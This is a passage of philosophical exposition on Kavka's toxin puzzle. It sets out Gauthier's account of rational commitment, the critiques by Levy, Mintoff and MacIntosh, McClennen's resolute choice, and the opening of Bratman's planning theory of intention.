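Making people a real offer would be more informative, with a harmless but disgusting drink and a prize large enough to make drinking it worthwhile. The intention would be the hardest thing to measure, because participants would have a strong incentive to say they had it, which would make their reports unreliable. An experimenter could check whether they made preparations to drink, such as moving a dinner to another evening. But if they knew that the prize depended on this, they would move the dinner to get the money.

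The experimenter would also need to ask participants how likely they thought they were to drink, what reason they saw to drink, and whether they expected even to pick up the glass. Having them bet on their own forecasts would be a poor way to encourage honest answers, because anyone who bet on drinking would then have a reason to drink. Mele's explanation predicts that nobody who is convinced they won't try to drink will have the intention. To test this against explanations based on reasons, the experiment would need some participants who expected to drink but saw no reason to.

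Comparison groups would help to show what prevented people from forming the intention. One group could be paid for drinking the disgusting drink, and another for intending to drink plain water. If people could intend to drink the water but not the disgusting drink, this would support the view that the obstacle is the reasons against the act. If they struggled with the water too, Hieronymi's doubts about planning to act on a whim would look more plausible.

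Finally, the experimenter would have to pay the prize before the time for drinking and then record who drank. A participant who did not drink might still have intended to the night before, since people change their minds. Drinking would also be hard to interpret, because a participant might drink out of a feeling that she owed it to the experimenter after taking the money, a reason that the woman in Kavka's story does not have.

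## Does a rational plan make it rational to drink?

David Gauthier thinks that the woman in Kavka's story would have a reason to drink the toxin even after receiving the money. She owes the billionaire nothing, and drinking will only make her ill. Her reason is that drinking is part of the best course of action she could have chosen the night before. Gauthier (1994) reaches this conclusion in *Assure and Threaten* through a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume.

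### Two farmers at harvest

As in the earlier harvest example, your neighbour will help you next week if he expects you to help him the week after, and you would both do better harvesting together than alone. But you are selling your farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so you needn't worry about next year or your reputation. You also don't care about him. You are a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so you can't trick him.

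If you choose each act by asking what will make your life go best from then on, you will not return his help. He knows this, so he leaves you to harvest alone. You would have done better if you could have sincerely assured him of your help, even counting the work of helping him. But you cannot sincerely assure someone that you will do something when you know you will have sufficient reason not to.

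Gauthier objects that deliberating act by act in this way defeats its own aim. You want your life to go as well as possible and make no mistakes in pursuing this, yet you end up worse off than somebody who deliberates differently.

You might answer that you have done as well as someone like you can. People who care about their neighbours would do better, and so would gifted liars, but that doesn't show you reasoned badly. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit what you can do the way lacking a talent does. You could help your neighbour, and you would if you thought you had sufficient reason to. If acting on your reasons predictably leaves you worse off than you could have been, he suspects you have misidentified your reasons.

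Gauthier doesn't think you can solve the problem by weighing the same reasons differently at different times. On this proposal, you can offer the assurance before the harvest because you then give most weight to the whole course of action, but you stay at home afterwards because the burden of helping now weighs most with you. Gauthier objects that to give a sincere assurance, you must believe that you will help, and you can't believe this if you foresee how you will weigh your reasons when the time comes.

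A more stubborn objector, who Gauthier suggests might be Parfit, says that you should convince yourself that returning the help is rational, even though it isn't. Gauthier finds nothing inconsistent in this position, but he thinks it is a mistake to accept an account that makes good deliberation self-defeating if we can find one that doesn't.

### Judging ways of deliberating

The objector relies on a comparison with belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, so a belief can be useful and still be false. The objector thinks a habit of returning help can likewise be useful even though each act of returning it is irrational.

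Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, but Gauthier denies that acts have a comparable standard of their own. You care about how your life goes, and your way of deliberating affects this through the acts you choose and the acts it makes possible. For example, you can sincerely offer to return someone's help only if your deliberation will lead you to return it. So Gauthier calls a way of deliberating rational if using it is best for your life overall, including the effects of what it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if you know that another act would be better for you from now on.

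By this test, the woman with the vial should not deliberate act by act, because someone who does will never drink the toxin or collect the million.

### The procedure

Gauthier still has to say which way of deliberating passes the test. He begins with intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with your earlier acts if you could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending to do this one. Suppose you buy a plane ticket to Boston, planning to use it. Staying at home is compatible with having bought it, because you could have bought it with no intention of flying. But refusing to help your neighbour is incompatible with having sincerely assured him you would.

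A rule that always restricted you to compatible acts would be too strict. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for a very important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience him, it is rational to break the promise.

Gauthier then considers a rule that lets you ignore any commitment it was irrational to make, but this is too lax. Suppose you offer $100 for something when you should have known that its owner would have sold it for $50. Your offer was a mistake, so under this rule you could take the object and pay nothing. An owner who knew you thought like this would be foolish to deal with you, and you would lose a purchase that was worth $100 to you.

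What separates the two cases is whether you would have done better to make no commitment at all. You would have done better not to promise the meeting, but not to make no offer for the object. Gauthier turns this into a general procedure, which he presents as a first approximation:

1. Look at the acts now open to you and check whether any of them is intentionally incompatible with something you did earlier. If none is, choose the act that you expect to make your life go best from now on.
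2. If some are, set them aside. Find the best of the remaining acts and estimate how well your life would go if you did it.
3. Estimate how well your life would have gone if you had made no commitment of this kind.
4. If the estimate in step 2 is at least as good as the one in step 3, do the act you found in step 2. If it is worse, ignore the commitment and do whatever is now best.

The estimate in step 3 is only a benchmark, since you can no longer choose the past it describes. You may also end up keeping a commitment even if you ignore it when deciding what to do. If you offered $100 on a foolish whim, for example, paying may still be best if refusing would ruin your reputation.

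### Why she should drink

Suppose the woman formed the intention at midnight and the money has arrived. She could not have formed it while intending to leave the vial alone, so leaving it alone is incompatible with having formed the intention, and by step 2 drinking is her only option. If she drinks, she ends up with $990,000, whereas she would have $0 if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. This comparison excludes the $1,000,000 she could have by not drinking.

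Under this procedure, she should abandon the plan if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had made no commitment. If the billionaire went bankrupt overnight and never paid, drinking would leave her with −$10,000 instead of $0, so she should pour the toxin away. She can know this at midnight and still intend to drink, much as you can intend to go to dinner on Friday even though you would stay home if the restaurant burned down.

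Gauthier also tries to make drinking seem less strange. Suppose you could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning, and the donor would accept this as evidence of your intention. The night would be miserable, but well worth enduring for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational just to decide to drink, since this gets you the same money without the night on the couch.

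This shows that the million is worth getting ill for, which Kavka never denied, but not that drinking is rational, because a woman on the couch has no decision left to make in the morning. Gauthier expects this objection and answers that his critics' view leaves a rational person trying to outwit her own rationality. They think it is mad to drink, but he thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

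Both sides could be right about what they call mad, because it might be good to be the sort of person who drinks the toxin and still irrational to drink it. Gauthier's case therefore depends on his claim that there is no separate standard for judging the act.

### Threats that fail

The same procedure gives a very different result for threats. Gauthier imagines two neighbours whose farms lie on a lane to the public road. They have always shared the work of maintaining the stretch they both use. One plans to stop, because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin unless he does his share, but he stops regardless.

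If she carries out the threat, they will both have a ruined lane. If she had made no threat, he would still have stopped, and she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers to a ruined one. Carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so she should keep mending the lane. Since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

If you assure your neighbour that you will help with his harvest after he helps with yours, and the assurance works, you then have to decide whether to keep it. A threat is different, because you face the choice of carrying it out only after it has failed to do you any good.

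In 1984 Gauthier held that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. As Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier's theory, a disposition is rational if we can expect that having it will be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Lewis cited Gauthier's 1984 paper for the conclusion that it is right to carry out the intention to retaliate, which is the opposite extreme from Kenny's view.

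In the earlier numerical example, a sincere nuclear threat cuts the expected loss from 50 to 2. On the 1984 view, this makes it rational to form the intention to retaliate, and therefore to retaliate if the enemy attacks anyway. On the 1994 view, the defender compares her loss if she retaliates, which is 200, with what she would have lost if she had made no threat. Assuming that an enemy whom the threat did not deter would have attacked without it too, she would have lost only 100, so she should not retaliate.

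Gauthier changed his mind because of cases in which a threat fails. On his earlier view, the person who made the threat confirms that her original reasoning was sound given what she knew, then carries out the threat. But she made it believing it was the best thing to do, and she now knows it has made her life worse, even if she had thought it would probably fail and had judged the gamble worthwhile. Gauthier could no longer see how carrying out the threat would serve her aim. He admits that this was somewhat embarrassing, since he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once.

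The woman with the vial gets no such bad news. By the afternoon she has the money and has to decide whether to drink the toxin, as she expected.

### Bad luck and policies

The 1994 procedure creates a new difficulty when a commitment involves luck. Gauthier illustrates it with another offer of help between neighbours, using numbers for how well each person's life goes. If your neighbour does not help you, he gets 9 and you get 5. If he helps you and you help him back, he gets 10, and you have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. If he helps you and you don't help him back, he gets 0 and you get 10.

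Assuring him that you will help him whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to you, which is more than 5. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word will leave you with 0, and you would have had 5 without the commitment. By the procedure, you should then break your word. The most you can sincerely say is that you will return the help if you are lucky. This is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, and he can have 9 by staying at home. So he stays at home, and you get 5.

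| Commitment | If you keep it | If you had never made it | Should you keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin, once paid | $990,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Retaliating after a failed threat | Loss of 200 | Loss of 100 | No |
| Returning the help, if lucky | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Returning the help, if unlucky | 0 | 5 | No |

This is uncomfortable for Gauthier. He objected to deliberating act by act because a rational person misses a benefit when her neighbour can predict how she will reason, and the same thing has happened here.

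Gauthier's solution is to assess policies as well as single commitments. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on one occasion may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without one, Gauthier thinks it is rational to retaliate this time too.

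The same reasoning can apply to the neighbours. Suppose you expect to make ten deals like the one above and have a policy of always keeping your word. On average you would get 64 in total, compared with 50 if you made no deals. Even if you are unlucky in the first deal, you can still expect 57.6 from all ten, so it is rational to keep your word and take the 0. But a farmer who is about to leave for Florida, with no earlier deals behind him, has no other gains to make up for his bad luck.

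Policies also make some threats rational, as long as the gains from the threats that work outweigh the losses from carrying out the ones that fail. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would require you to bring utter disaster on yourself if they failed. No policy could have brought you enough benefit to make up for that disaster, so you would not carry out the threat. You therefore can't sincerely make it, and no policy you could rationally adopt would include it.

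The difficulty with this solution is deciding what counts as one policy. If the farmer treats the failed threat about the lane as part of a general policy of keeping her commitments, the gains from a lifetime of kept promises might justify letting the lane fall into ruin, but they won't if she treats it as part of a policy about lanes. Gauthier's account needs a way to choose between these descriptions, and he says the account will need further refinement.

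By 1994, Gauthier had stopped claiming that it is rational to carry out a catastrophic threat, but he still thought it rational to drink the toxin. He returned to the case in "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle", a chapter in the essay collection for Kavka, *Rational Commitment and Social Justice* (1998).

He also conceded that his own account does not always let a rational person do as well as possible. On his account, you could not sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, even if making it might save you from a serious misfortune. He thinks no account can avoid this kind of problem, because what seems best before you act can differ from what seems best afterwards. This weakens his original argument, because if every account of rational deliberation sometimes defeats its own aim, he can't refute act-by-act deliberation just by showing that it does.

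### Does a good plan justify each of its parts?

Levy considers two arguments that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. The first, which he does not attribute to Gauthier, is that the woman made a promise to herself by forming the intention to drink and now has an obligation to keep it.

Levy denies that this obligation could be moral. The agent's only motive was to get rich, and it is hard to see how she could owe anything to her past self, who wanted the money and got it. At most she has a practical obligation based on her own interests, but avoiding a day's illness serves those interests better than keeping the promise. A defender of the obligation could object that Levy counts only what happens from the afternoon onwards, and that the promise helped to earn the million. This is Gauthier's argument, and it doesn't need the idea of a promise.

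Levy's main objection to Gauthier is that comparing plans doesn't settle which act is best. Intending to drink and then drinking is better than never intending to drink, but by the afternoon the only choice is whether to drink, and not drinking is better. Gauthier calls the plan rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative plan. Levy says the same standard should apply to acts, so drinking should be rational only if it has a better outcome than not drinking, and it doesn't.

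To resist this, Gauthier has to show that drinking is rational because it is part of a rational plan. He can't say that the plan is rational because each of its parts is, since that would assume that drinking is rational. Levy allows that people may do better overall if they stick to rational plans, but some of those plans could still contain irrational acts. Gauthier also can't appeal to the benefits of believing that drinking is rational, because a beneficial belief can be false.

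Levy says that Gauthier gives no explicit argument for the step from plan to act. This seems unfair to the 1994 paper, where the comparison with belief is meant to supply one. If there is no independent standard for single acts, then outcomes are a test of ways of deliberating, and Levy's appeal to parity has no support. But Gauthier defends this mostly by saying that there is no reason to think such a standard exists, and Levy could reply that the agent's own aim provides it. She wants her life to go well, and it would go better if she did not drink this afternoon. Gauthier agrees that this is a fact about the act, independent of how she deliberates, but denies that it makes drinking irrational.

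It is therefore hard to say that either side has refuted the other.

### How could an intention be a reason?

Even if Gauthier is right that the woman needs a reason to drink, it may seem mysterious how deciding to drink could give her one. Mele devotes most of his 1996 paper to criticising Gauthier's and McClennen's views on the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. His computer example already suggests one worry, that an intention is not itself a reason to act on it.

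The philosopher Howard Sobel compares Gauthier's view to magic, because on that view forming a useful intention makes the act rational. But Sobel also gives an example in which something like this seems to happen. Someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. He will pay you at once and doesn't care whether you hand it over. It seems you could easily form the intention and get the nickel, even though handing over the pencil is a slight bother.

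Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, starts from this example and from a more ordinary one, in which you accept $30 now to mow a man's lawn while he is away for ten weeks. Before you agreed, you had no reason to mow it. Afterwards, nobody would call you irrational for mowing it because you intended to. Mintoff lists four possible explanations:

- An intention is just a combination of desires and perhaps beliefs, so forming one gives you a new desire to act on.
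- An intention is a different kind of state from a desire, and gives you a reason of its own. This is Gauthier's view.
- Forming the intention removes the alternatives, so that the intended act is the best one left.
- Forming the intention changes your preferences indirectly, for example because you like to stick to your decisions.

Mintoff had rejected the first explanation in earlier work. The third would help the woman with the vial. Sobel suggests that some people might be able to make irrevocable decisions, as if a woman handcuffed herself to the stove to avoid answering the door, but "all in her head". Mintoff answers that being unable to do something is different from intending not to do it. A handcuffed woman may still badly want to open the door, and she can't reconsider if she finds she has made a mistake. If the woman with the vial could do this to herself, she would drink the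 toxin, but she would not have met the billionaire's condition.

Mintoff argues against the fourth explanation with an example about driving to San Francisco. You have no preference between Route 101 and Route 280, and you arbitrarily settle on the 101. Then you hear that a new section has made the 280 slightly more convenient. You have not yet acted on your decision, and you would lose nothing by changing your mind, so you should obviously take the 280. But if you value sticking to decisions more than the small improvement, you will still take the 101.

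Gauthier's procedure works well in this example. Taking the 280 is incompatible with your earlier decision to take the 101, so you compare taking the 101 with what would have happened if you had made no decision. You would have heard the news and taken the 280, which is better. The commitment therefore fails the test, and you can ignore it.

Mintoff concludes that if the other explanations fail, we have reason to look closely at Gauthier's. He doesn't claim to have removed the mystery that Sobel complains of. His argument also starts from cases in which forming an intention seems to make an act rational, and someone who thinks drinking the toxin is irrational won't count the toxin case among them. The pencil case is a poor substitute for it, because handing over a pencil takes almost no effort, and a preference for doing what one said one would do could easily outweigh that.

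### After the money arrives

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theory leads to the same choices as the act-by-act view it was supposed to replace. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. On Gauthier's theory, an intention is worth having because of what it leads other people to do for you. Once they have done it, a different intention becomes more useful. After your neighbour has helped with your harvest, you would do better to intend not to help him in return. He can foresee that you will switch, so he doesn't help.

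In the toxin case, the woman earns a million dollars if she intends at midnight to drink the toxin. At ten the next morning, she has nothing more to gain from that intention, and acting on it could make her ill. If she is rational, she will then replace it with an intention to leave the vial alone. She can foresee this, so she can't form the intention to drink in the first place.

Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that someone who would switch in this way doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because other people would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that would stop her from switching. The woman still has all the desires that made the midnight intention worth forming, but by the morning a different intention serves them better.

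If she follows the four steps exactly, she won't switch, because she could not have intended to drink while planning to replace that intention in the morning. Forming the new intention is therefore incompatible with the one she formed at midnight, and she should reject it for the same reason she rejects leaving the vial alone. MacIntosh's objection is stronger if we ask why she should keep following the four steps at all. Gauthier recommends them because a person who uses them can expect a better life, but at ten in the morning she can expect a better life if she stops using them for a day.

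Gauthier would say that we should judge a way of deliberating by the whole effect of using it, rather than judge it again each time we act. But he does let a person who has made a threat reconsider in light of how things have turned out. For him, the difference is that someone whose threat has failed has learned that things went badly, while someone deciding whether to drink the toxin has not.

MacIntosh thinks this difference is too small to justify treating the two kinds of case differently. Someone who drinks the toxin or returns her neighbour's help knows that she could do better by not doing it, and so does someone who carries out a failed threat. Only the first is still better off than if she had made no commitment. But if a rational person can knowingly pass up an advantage in one case, MacIntosh asks why she can't in the other. He also points out that, by Gauthier's own test, the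 right way of deliberating is the one that can be expected to make life go best. It should therefore allow deterrent threats, which are very likely to prevent a disaster.

MacIntosh's own solution is to change what you want. He holds that it is always rational to do whatever best satisfies the desires you have when you act. When you would benefit from forming an intention that your present desires oppose, he thinks you should first replace them with desires that the intended act would satisfy. For example, a person who needs her neighbour's cooperation should come to care more about keeping her promises than about what she originally wanted.

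If the woman with the vial could do this, she could easily form the intention and drink. But she would then be someone who takes satisfaction in keeping her word to herself, or who wants to drink for some other reason, and Kavka chose a woman who is not like that. MacIntosh's proposal is about how she might become such a person by midnight. It also concedes that, as long as she wants only the money and her health, her intention gives her no good reason to drink.

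### Helping with the harvest without drinking the toxin

Gauthier treats the harvest and toxin cases as the same problem. If the harvest case shows that deliberating one act at a time is a mistake, the toxin case should be another example of that mistake.

Mintoff (1996) uses an extended version of Bratman's theory of intention to argue that it can be rational to act on a rationally formed intention to cooperate, without accepting that it is rational to carry out apocalyptic threats or to drink the toxin pointlessly. This view would suit the many people who think the farmer should help and the woman should pour the toxin away.

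One obvious difference is that the neighbour has spent days in the farmer's fields because he trusted him, and will lose by it if the farmer stays at home, whereas nobody loses anything if the woman doesn't drink. Gauthier can't appeal to this difference, since he says his argument is about rationality and not morality, and he makes the farmer indifferent to his neighbour. But readers may not share that indifference. If they think the farmer should help because he would otherwise be cheating someone, their reaction to the harvest gives them no reason to think the woman should drink.

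## What does resolute choice recommend?

Edward McClennen agrees with Gauthier that a rational woman would form the intention, take the money and then drink the toxin. Gauthier argues that she should compare drinking with never having committed to drink. McClennen instead argues from a general theory of choices over time, which he set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

Van Hees and Roy model the billionaire's offer as a decision tree with two steps. If the woman doesn't form the intention to drink the toxin at midnight, she has $0. If she does, she can drink it the next afternoon and end up with $990,000, or not drink it and end up with $1,000,000.

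### Three ways to plan

McClennen distinguishes myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents by how they deal with choices they will face later. The differences are easiest to see in a case of temptation. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma, 2017) gives the example of someone who likes to stream a TV show during her coffee break. When the break starts, she most wants to watch one episode. She would rather watch none than two, because two would leave her work unfinished. But after one episode, she wants to watch another.

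A myopic agent plans to watch one episode without considering what she will want afterwards, and ends up watching two. A sophisticated agent predicts that she would watch the second, concludes that stopping after one is not an option, and watches nothing. A resolute agent decides to watch one, watches it and goes back to work.

In the toxin case, the myopic woman aims for the best result on the tree, $1,000,000, by planning to form the intention tonight and leave the vial alone tomorrow. As in Kavka's story, this plan defeats itself, so she gets nothing. She would do better if she were even more short-sighted. If she settled on drinking without asking what she would want tomorrow, she could win the money and then change her mind. Levy restates Kavka's argument as the claim that nobody who understands the offer can be this myopic, because anyone who understands it can't help thinking tonight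 about what she will prefer tomorrow afternoon.

The sophisticated woman foresees that she won't drink the toxin, so she can't plan to drink it, and she also gets $0. The resolute woman decides at midnight to drink it, does so the next afternoon, and ends up with $990,000.

### What the resolute agent gives up

The economist Robert Strotz, who began the formal study of such conflicts in 1956, called a plan dynamically inconsistent if the person who adopts it would later depart from it. An agent is dynamically consistent if she follows her plan at each later choice, unless she has learned something new.

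McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, defines separability as the requirement that an agent choose at any point in a decision tree as she would if what remains of the tree from there were a new problem with nothing before it. In the toxin version of this new problem, a woman with a million dollars in the bank finds a vial of toxin on her table, and nobody has ever offered her anything for intending to drink it. She would leave it alone, so by separability the woman who won the prize should leave it alone too.

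| Agent | During the coffee break | Facing the billionaire | Separability | Dynamic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to watch one episode, watches two | Plans to win without drinking, gets $0 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Sophisticated | Watches nothing | Expects not to drink, gets $0 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Resolute | Plans to watch one, watches one | Plans to drink, drinks, gets $990,000 | Gives it up | Keeps it |

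*The last two columns describe each kind of agent in general. The myopic agent's inconsistency shows up in the coffee break, since in the toxin case she never gets as far as a second choice.*

People who accept separability needn't be short-sighted. They can save for retirement, as long as saving looks best from each point onwards. The dispute concerns cases like the toxin offer, where everything has happened as the agent expected, rather than cases where an agent changes a plan because of new information.

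McClennen was mainly concerned with a problem other than the toxin puzzle. In *Connections* (1990), the chapter of his book that compares his theory with other people's work, he says he has been trying to solve a problem for people who evaluate risks in ways that standard expected utility theory does not allow. Suppose a man prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people have preferences like these. Now suppose he has a 25% chance of getting to choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. Planning to gamble gives him a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8), and planning to play safe gives him a 25% chance of $3,000, so he plans to gamble. But if he gets to choose, he will want the certain $3,000.

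His tastes stay the same throughout, yet he wants to abandon his plan to gamble. A sophisticated chooser would plan to play safe from the start, while a resolute chooser would gamble as planned.

### The pragmatic argument

McClennen rejects separability because he thinks following it makes people worse off by their own standards. He still thinks we should judge choices by their consequences, but by the consequences of whole plans rather than of each choice separately.

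Sophisticated agents can sometimes get what they want by restricting their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his men tie him to the mast. McClennen calls such methods second best, because they use up resources and sacrifice freedom. If the billionaire allowed it, the sophisticated woman could pay a lawyer to draw up a contract that would ruin her if she didn't drink. She would then end up with $990,000 minus the lawyer's fee. The resolute woman gets the same result without the fee, even under Kavka's rules, which forbid the contract. Under those rules, keeping separability costs the sophisticated woman the whole $990,000.

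According to Levy, McClennen describes the toxin case as a "coordination problem" within a single person. The woman at midnight can win only if she can count on herself to drink the next afternoon. If she keeps separability, she can only predict what she will want later and adjust to it, as she would with a stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen shares Gauthier's view that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns, and so holds that rationality requires her to drink if she did well to adopt the plan.

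According to Thoma, McClennen thinks being resolute is worthwhile if it makes possible a series of choices that the agent judges, at every point, to be at least as good as what she would get by being sophisticated. The toxin case meets this condition because at midnight, the next afternoon and even while she is ill, the woman would rather have $990,000 than $0.

This comparison assumes that people can't intend to do what they fully expect not to do. Sophisticated agents work backwards through a tree, crossing out whatever they wouldn't choose at the end. In the toxin tree they cross out drinking, which leaves $1,000,000 as the result of forming the intention to drink. The sophisticated woman therefore seems to have an excellent reason to form it, but she can't intend to drink while expecting to leave the vial alone. If she could, she could collect $1,000,000 and end up $10,000 ahead of the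 resolute woman. So separability makes her lose the prize only if there is also some limit on what people can intend.

### Does she want to drink?

By the afternoon, the resolute woman has the money and the vial is in front of her. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) raises the worry that commitment is either redundant or irrational. We can understand what the resolute woman does next in two ways, one of which may make her commitment redundant and the other irrational.

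One possibility is that her plan has changed her preferences. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* points out that standard theory assumes, usually implicitly, that people's rankings of options don't depend on context. If we drop this assumption, the woman can prefer drinking the toxin when it completes a plan she was right to adopt, but prefer not to drink it if she merely comes across a vial, so when she carries out her plan, she drinks because she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman has recently suggested something similar, that there may be "rational pressure" to change your preferences when they conflict with a plan you should stick to.

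But it is hard to see where the new preference would come from, since the illness is as unpleasant as before. If she simply likes to complete her plans, she is too much like the person Kavka excluded, who takes pride in keeping promises to herself. If she adopts the preference because it will make her rich, we need to explain how she can do that when she can't adopt an intention for the same reason.

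This reading also makes resoluteness redundant. A sophisticated woman with the same preferences would foresee that she would want to drink, so she could form the intention and win. She could also keep separability, as long as the description of her afternoon choice included the fact that drinking would complete her plan.

The other possibility is that she would still prefer not to drink, but drinks anyway. This fits a distinction McClennen takes from John Rawls between two kinds of rule. A maxim summarises what has usually worked, so you can make an exception whenever you see that something else would work better. The rules of a practice limit what you may choose. Even a chess player who badly wants to win doesn't consider moving a rook diagonally. If the woman treats her plan as the second kind of rule, she won't reconsider whether to drink.

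However, a chess player who moves a rook diagonally hasn't won a game of chess, because the rules determine what counts as winning. The woman, by contrast, can get exactly what she wants by leaving the vial alone. She also isn't struggling against an overwhelming urge, because McClennen is concerned only with an agent who calmly reconsiders her plan at each new choice, not one whose willpower gives way. So the resolute woman has to drink the toxin calmly, knowing that she would prefer the result of not drinking.

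In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman compares this kind of view to "rule-worship", the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's criticism of utilitarians who keep to a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman also thinks that the benefits of a general way of planning can make it reasonable to stick to a particular plan, but he restricts this idea to avoid Smart's objection. He thinks McClennen's unrestricted version is less suitable for reflective people, though he conjectures that it may suit the design of an artificial planner. This seems plausible, because the designer can choose the most profitable way of planning without having to drink the toxin.

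### What she can still change

Defenders of separability think that only what you can still affect should matter to your choice. Suppose two women each have a million dollars and a vial of toxin. One inherited her money, and the other won it by intending to drink the toxin. Each can now affect only whether she gets ill. If the heiress should leave the vial alone, it is hard to see why the winner shouldn't do the same.

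The winner will be equally rich if she pours the toxin away. She might say that she has the money only because she planned to drink, but this explains only how she became rich.

Similar reasoning applies to past costs. If you have paid to see a dull film, sitting through the rest won't get your money back. Levy counts such sunk costs, along with promises, as "backward-looking" reasons, and notes that people often treat them as good reasons to continue a project. The winner's reason to drink looks similar, but is based on a past gain instead of a loss.

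McClennen could reply that the price of a film doesn't usually depend on whether you will stay to the end. If a cinema could read minds and gave a discount only to people who intended to stay, those who walk out of dull films would always pay full price, which is a real disadvantage of being such a person. But somebody who has already got the discount and is now bored still gains nothing by staying.

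Thoma criticises the comparison between coordinating with your past self and cooperating with another person. The comparison might seem to help, since the woman at midnight did her part and is relying on the woman in the afternoon to do hers. But if we treat the two as separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. She is like a farmer who returns from a break in harvesting his field to find that his neighbour has finished it, hoping for help in return. It would be nice of the farmer to help, but unless he cares about that, he has no instrumental reason to.

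Thoma thinks that if we treat the earlier and later selves as one person whose preferences have changed, the new preferences replace the old ones. Gauthier came to a similar view in a 1997 paper that Levy quotes, where he says it would make no sense for an agent to give weight to concerns she no longer has.

The woman with the vial hasn't changed her preferences, so this last objection doesn't apply to her, but the idea of cooperation has a different problem in her case. When the viewer gives in and watches a second episode, she frustrates the desire she had at the start of her break to finish her work. The woman with the vial frustrates nothing she wanted at midnight if she leaves it alone. She had to intend to drink in order to win, but she didn't need to actually drink. She wanted both the money and her health, and would have been delighted to learn that she would have them.

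### Two standards of success

Instrumental rationality is about serving your own ends. Theorists must therefore say what your ends are, and whether they are judging single acts or whole ways of deliberating. On the view Thoma calls preference-based instrumental rationality, the standard is your preferences between outcomes.

She argues that this standard defeats both Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments for resisting temptation. After one episode, the viewer prefers to watch a second, so by her standard at that moment, the best way of deliberating lets her continue. One could reply that her deeper desires still favour finishing her work, and that her preference for a second episode misrepresents them. But then stopping is rational just because it serves those desires, and we don't need a theory of resoluteness to explain why.

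Neither point carries over to the toxin case. The woman prefers $1,000,000 to $990,000, and $990,000 to $0, both at midnight and in the afternoon. So we can judge ways of deliberating by one fixed standard, and being resolute beats being sophisticated by $990,000. Her wish to avoid the illness also isn't a temporary lapse that hides what she really wants. Both sides can agree completely about her ends. They disagree about whether to judge her way of deliberating by those ends, as McClennen does, or the acts still open to her, as defenders of separability do.

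This makes the charge that the sophisticated woman does worse "by her own standards" ambiguous. She ends up with less money than she could have had, but a defender of separability can ask which of her choices was a mistake. She never reaches the second choice, and at midnight she couldn't have formed the intention while she was still disposed not to drink the toxin. McClennen would answer that her mistake was to keep that disposition.

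In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma examines a similar argument that expected utility theorists use on the other side. They defend a related requirement, that preferences between risky prospects should be separable, by showing that people who violate it can end up badly off by their own standards. Thoma argues that this defence fails once we ask whether those people's attitudes to risk are part of what they ultimately want. For example, if the man who prefers a certain $3,000 values certainty for its own sake, the theorists cannot show that his choices over time are irrational. McClennen avoids this difficulty in the toxin case because nobody doubts that the woman would rather have $990,000 than nothing.

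Still, McClennen's conclusion that it is rational to drink the toxin is much less popular than the idea that rational people can resist temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no widespread agreement with this conclusion, and notes that people who find it absurd will count it against his theory.

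## When is it rational to stick with a plan?

Michael Bratman agrees with McClennen that once you have made a plan, it should influence what you do later. But he thinks the woman with a million dollars in her account should pour the toxin away. He bases both views on an explanation of why people make plans.

### Why people plan

Bratman (1987) set out this account, the planning theory of intention, in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why we plan ahead instead of deciding what to do at each moment. We have limited time and attention for reasoning, so we can't keep starting from scratch. We also need to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at other times, which requires us to predict what we will do.

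In his 1992 paper, Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This is only a partial plan, because he hasn't decided how to get to the airport. Since he intends to fly, he needs to decide that too, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend then, so he compares a taxi with the bus. His intention also lets his spouse plan when to meet him.

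None of this would work if he reconsidered flying home every time it crossed his mind. So intentions need some resistance to reconsideration, and Bratman considers this resistance part of what an intention is. Donald Davidson, by contrast, compared an intention to an interim report, which you have no general reason to act on if your view of the situation turns out to be wrong.

### When to think again

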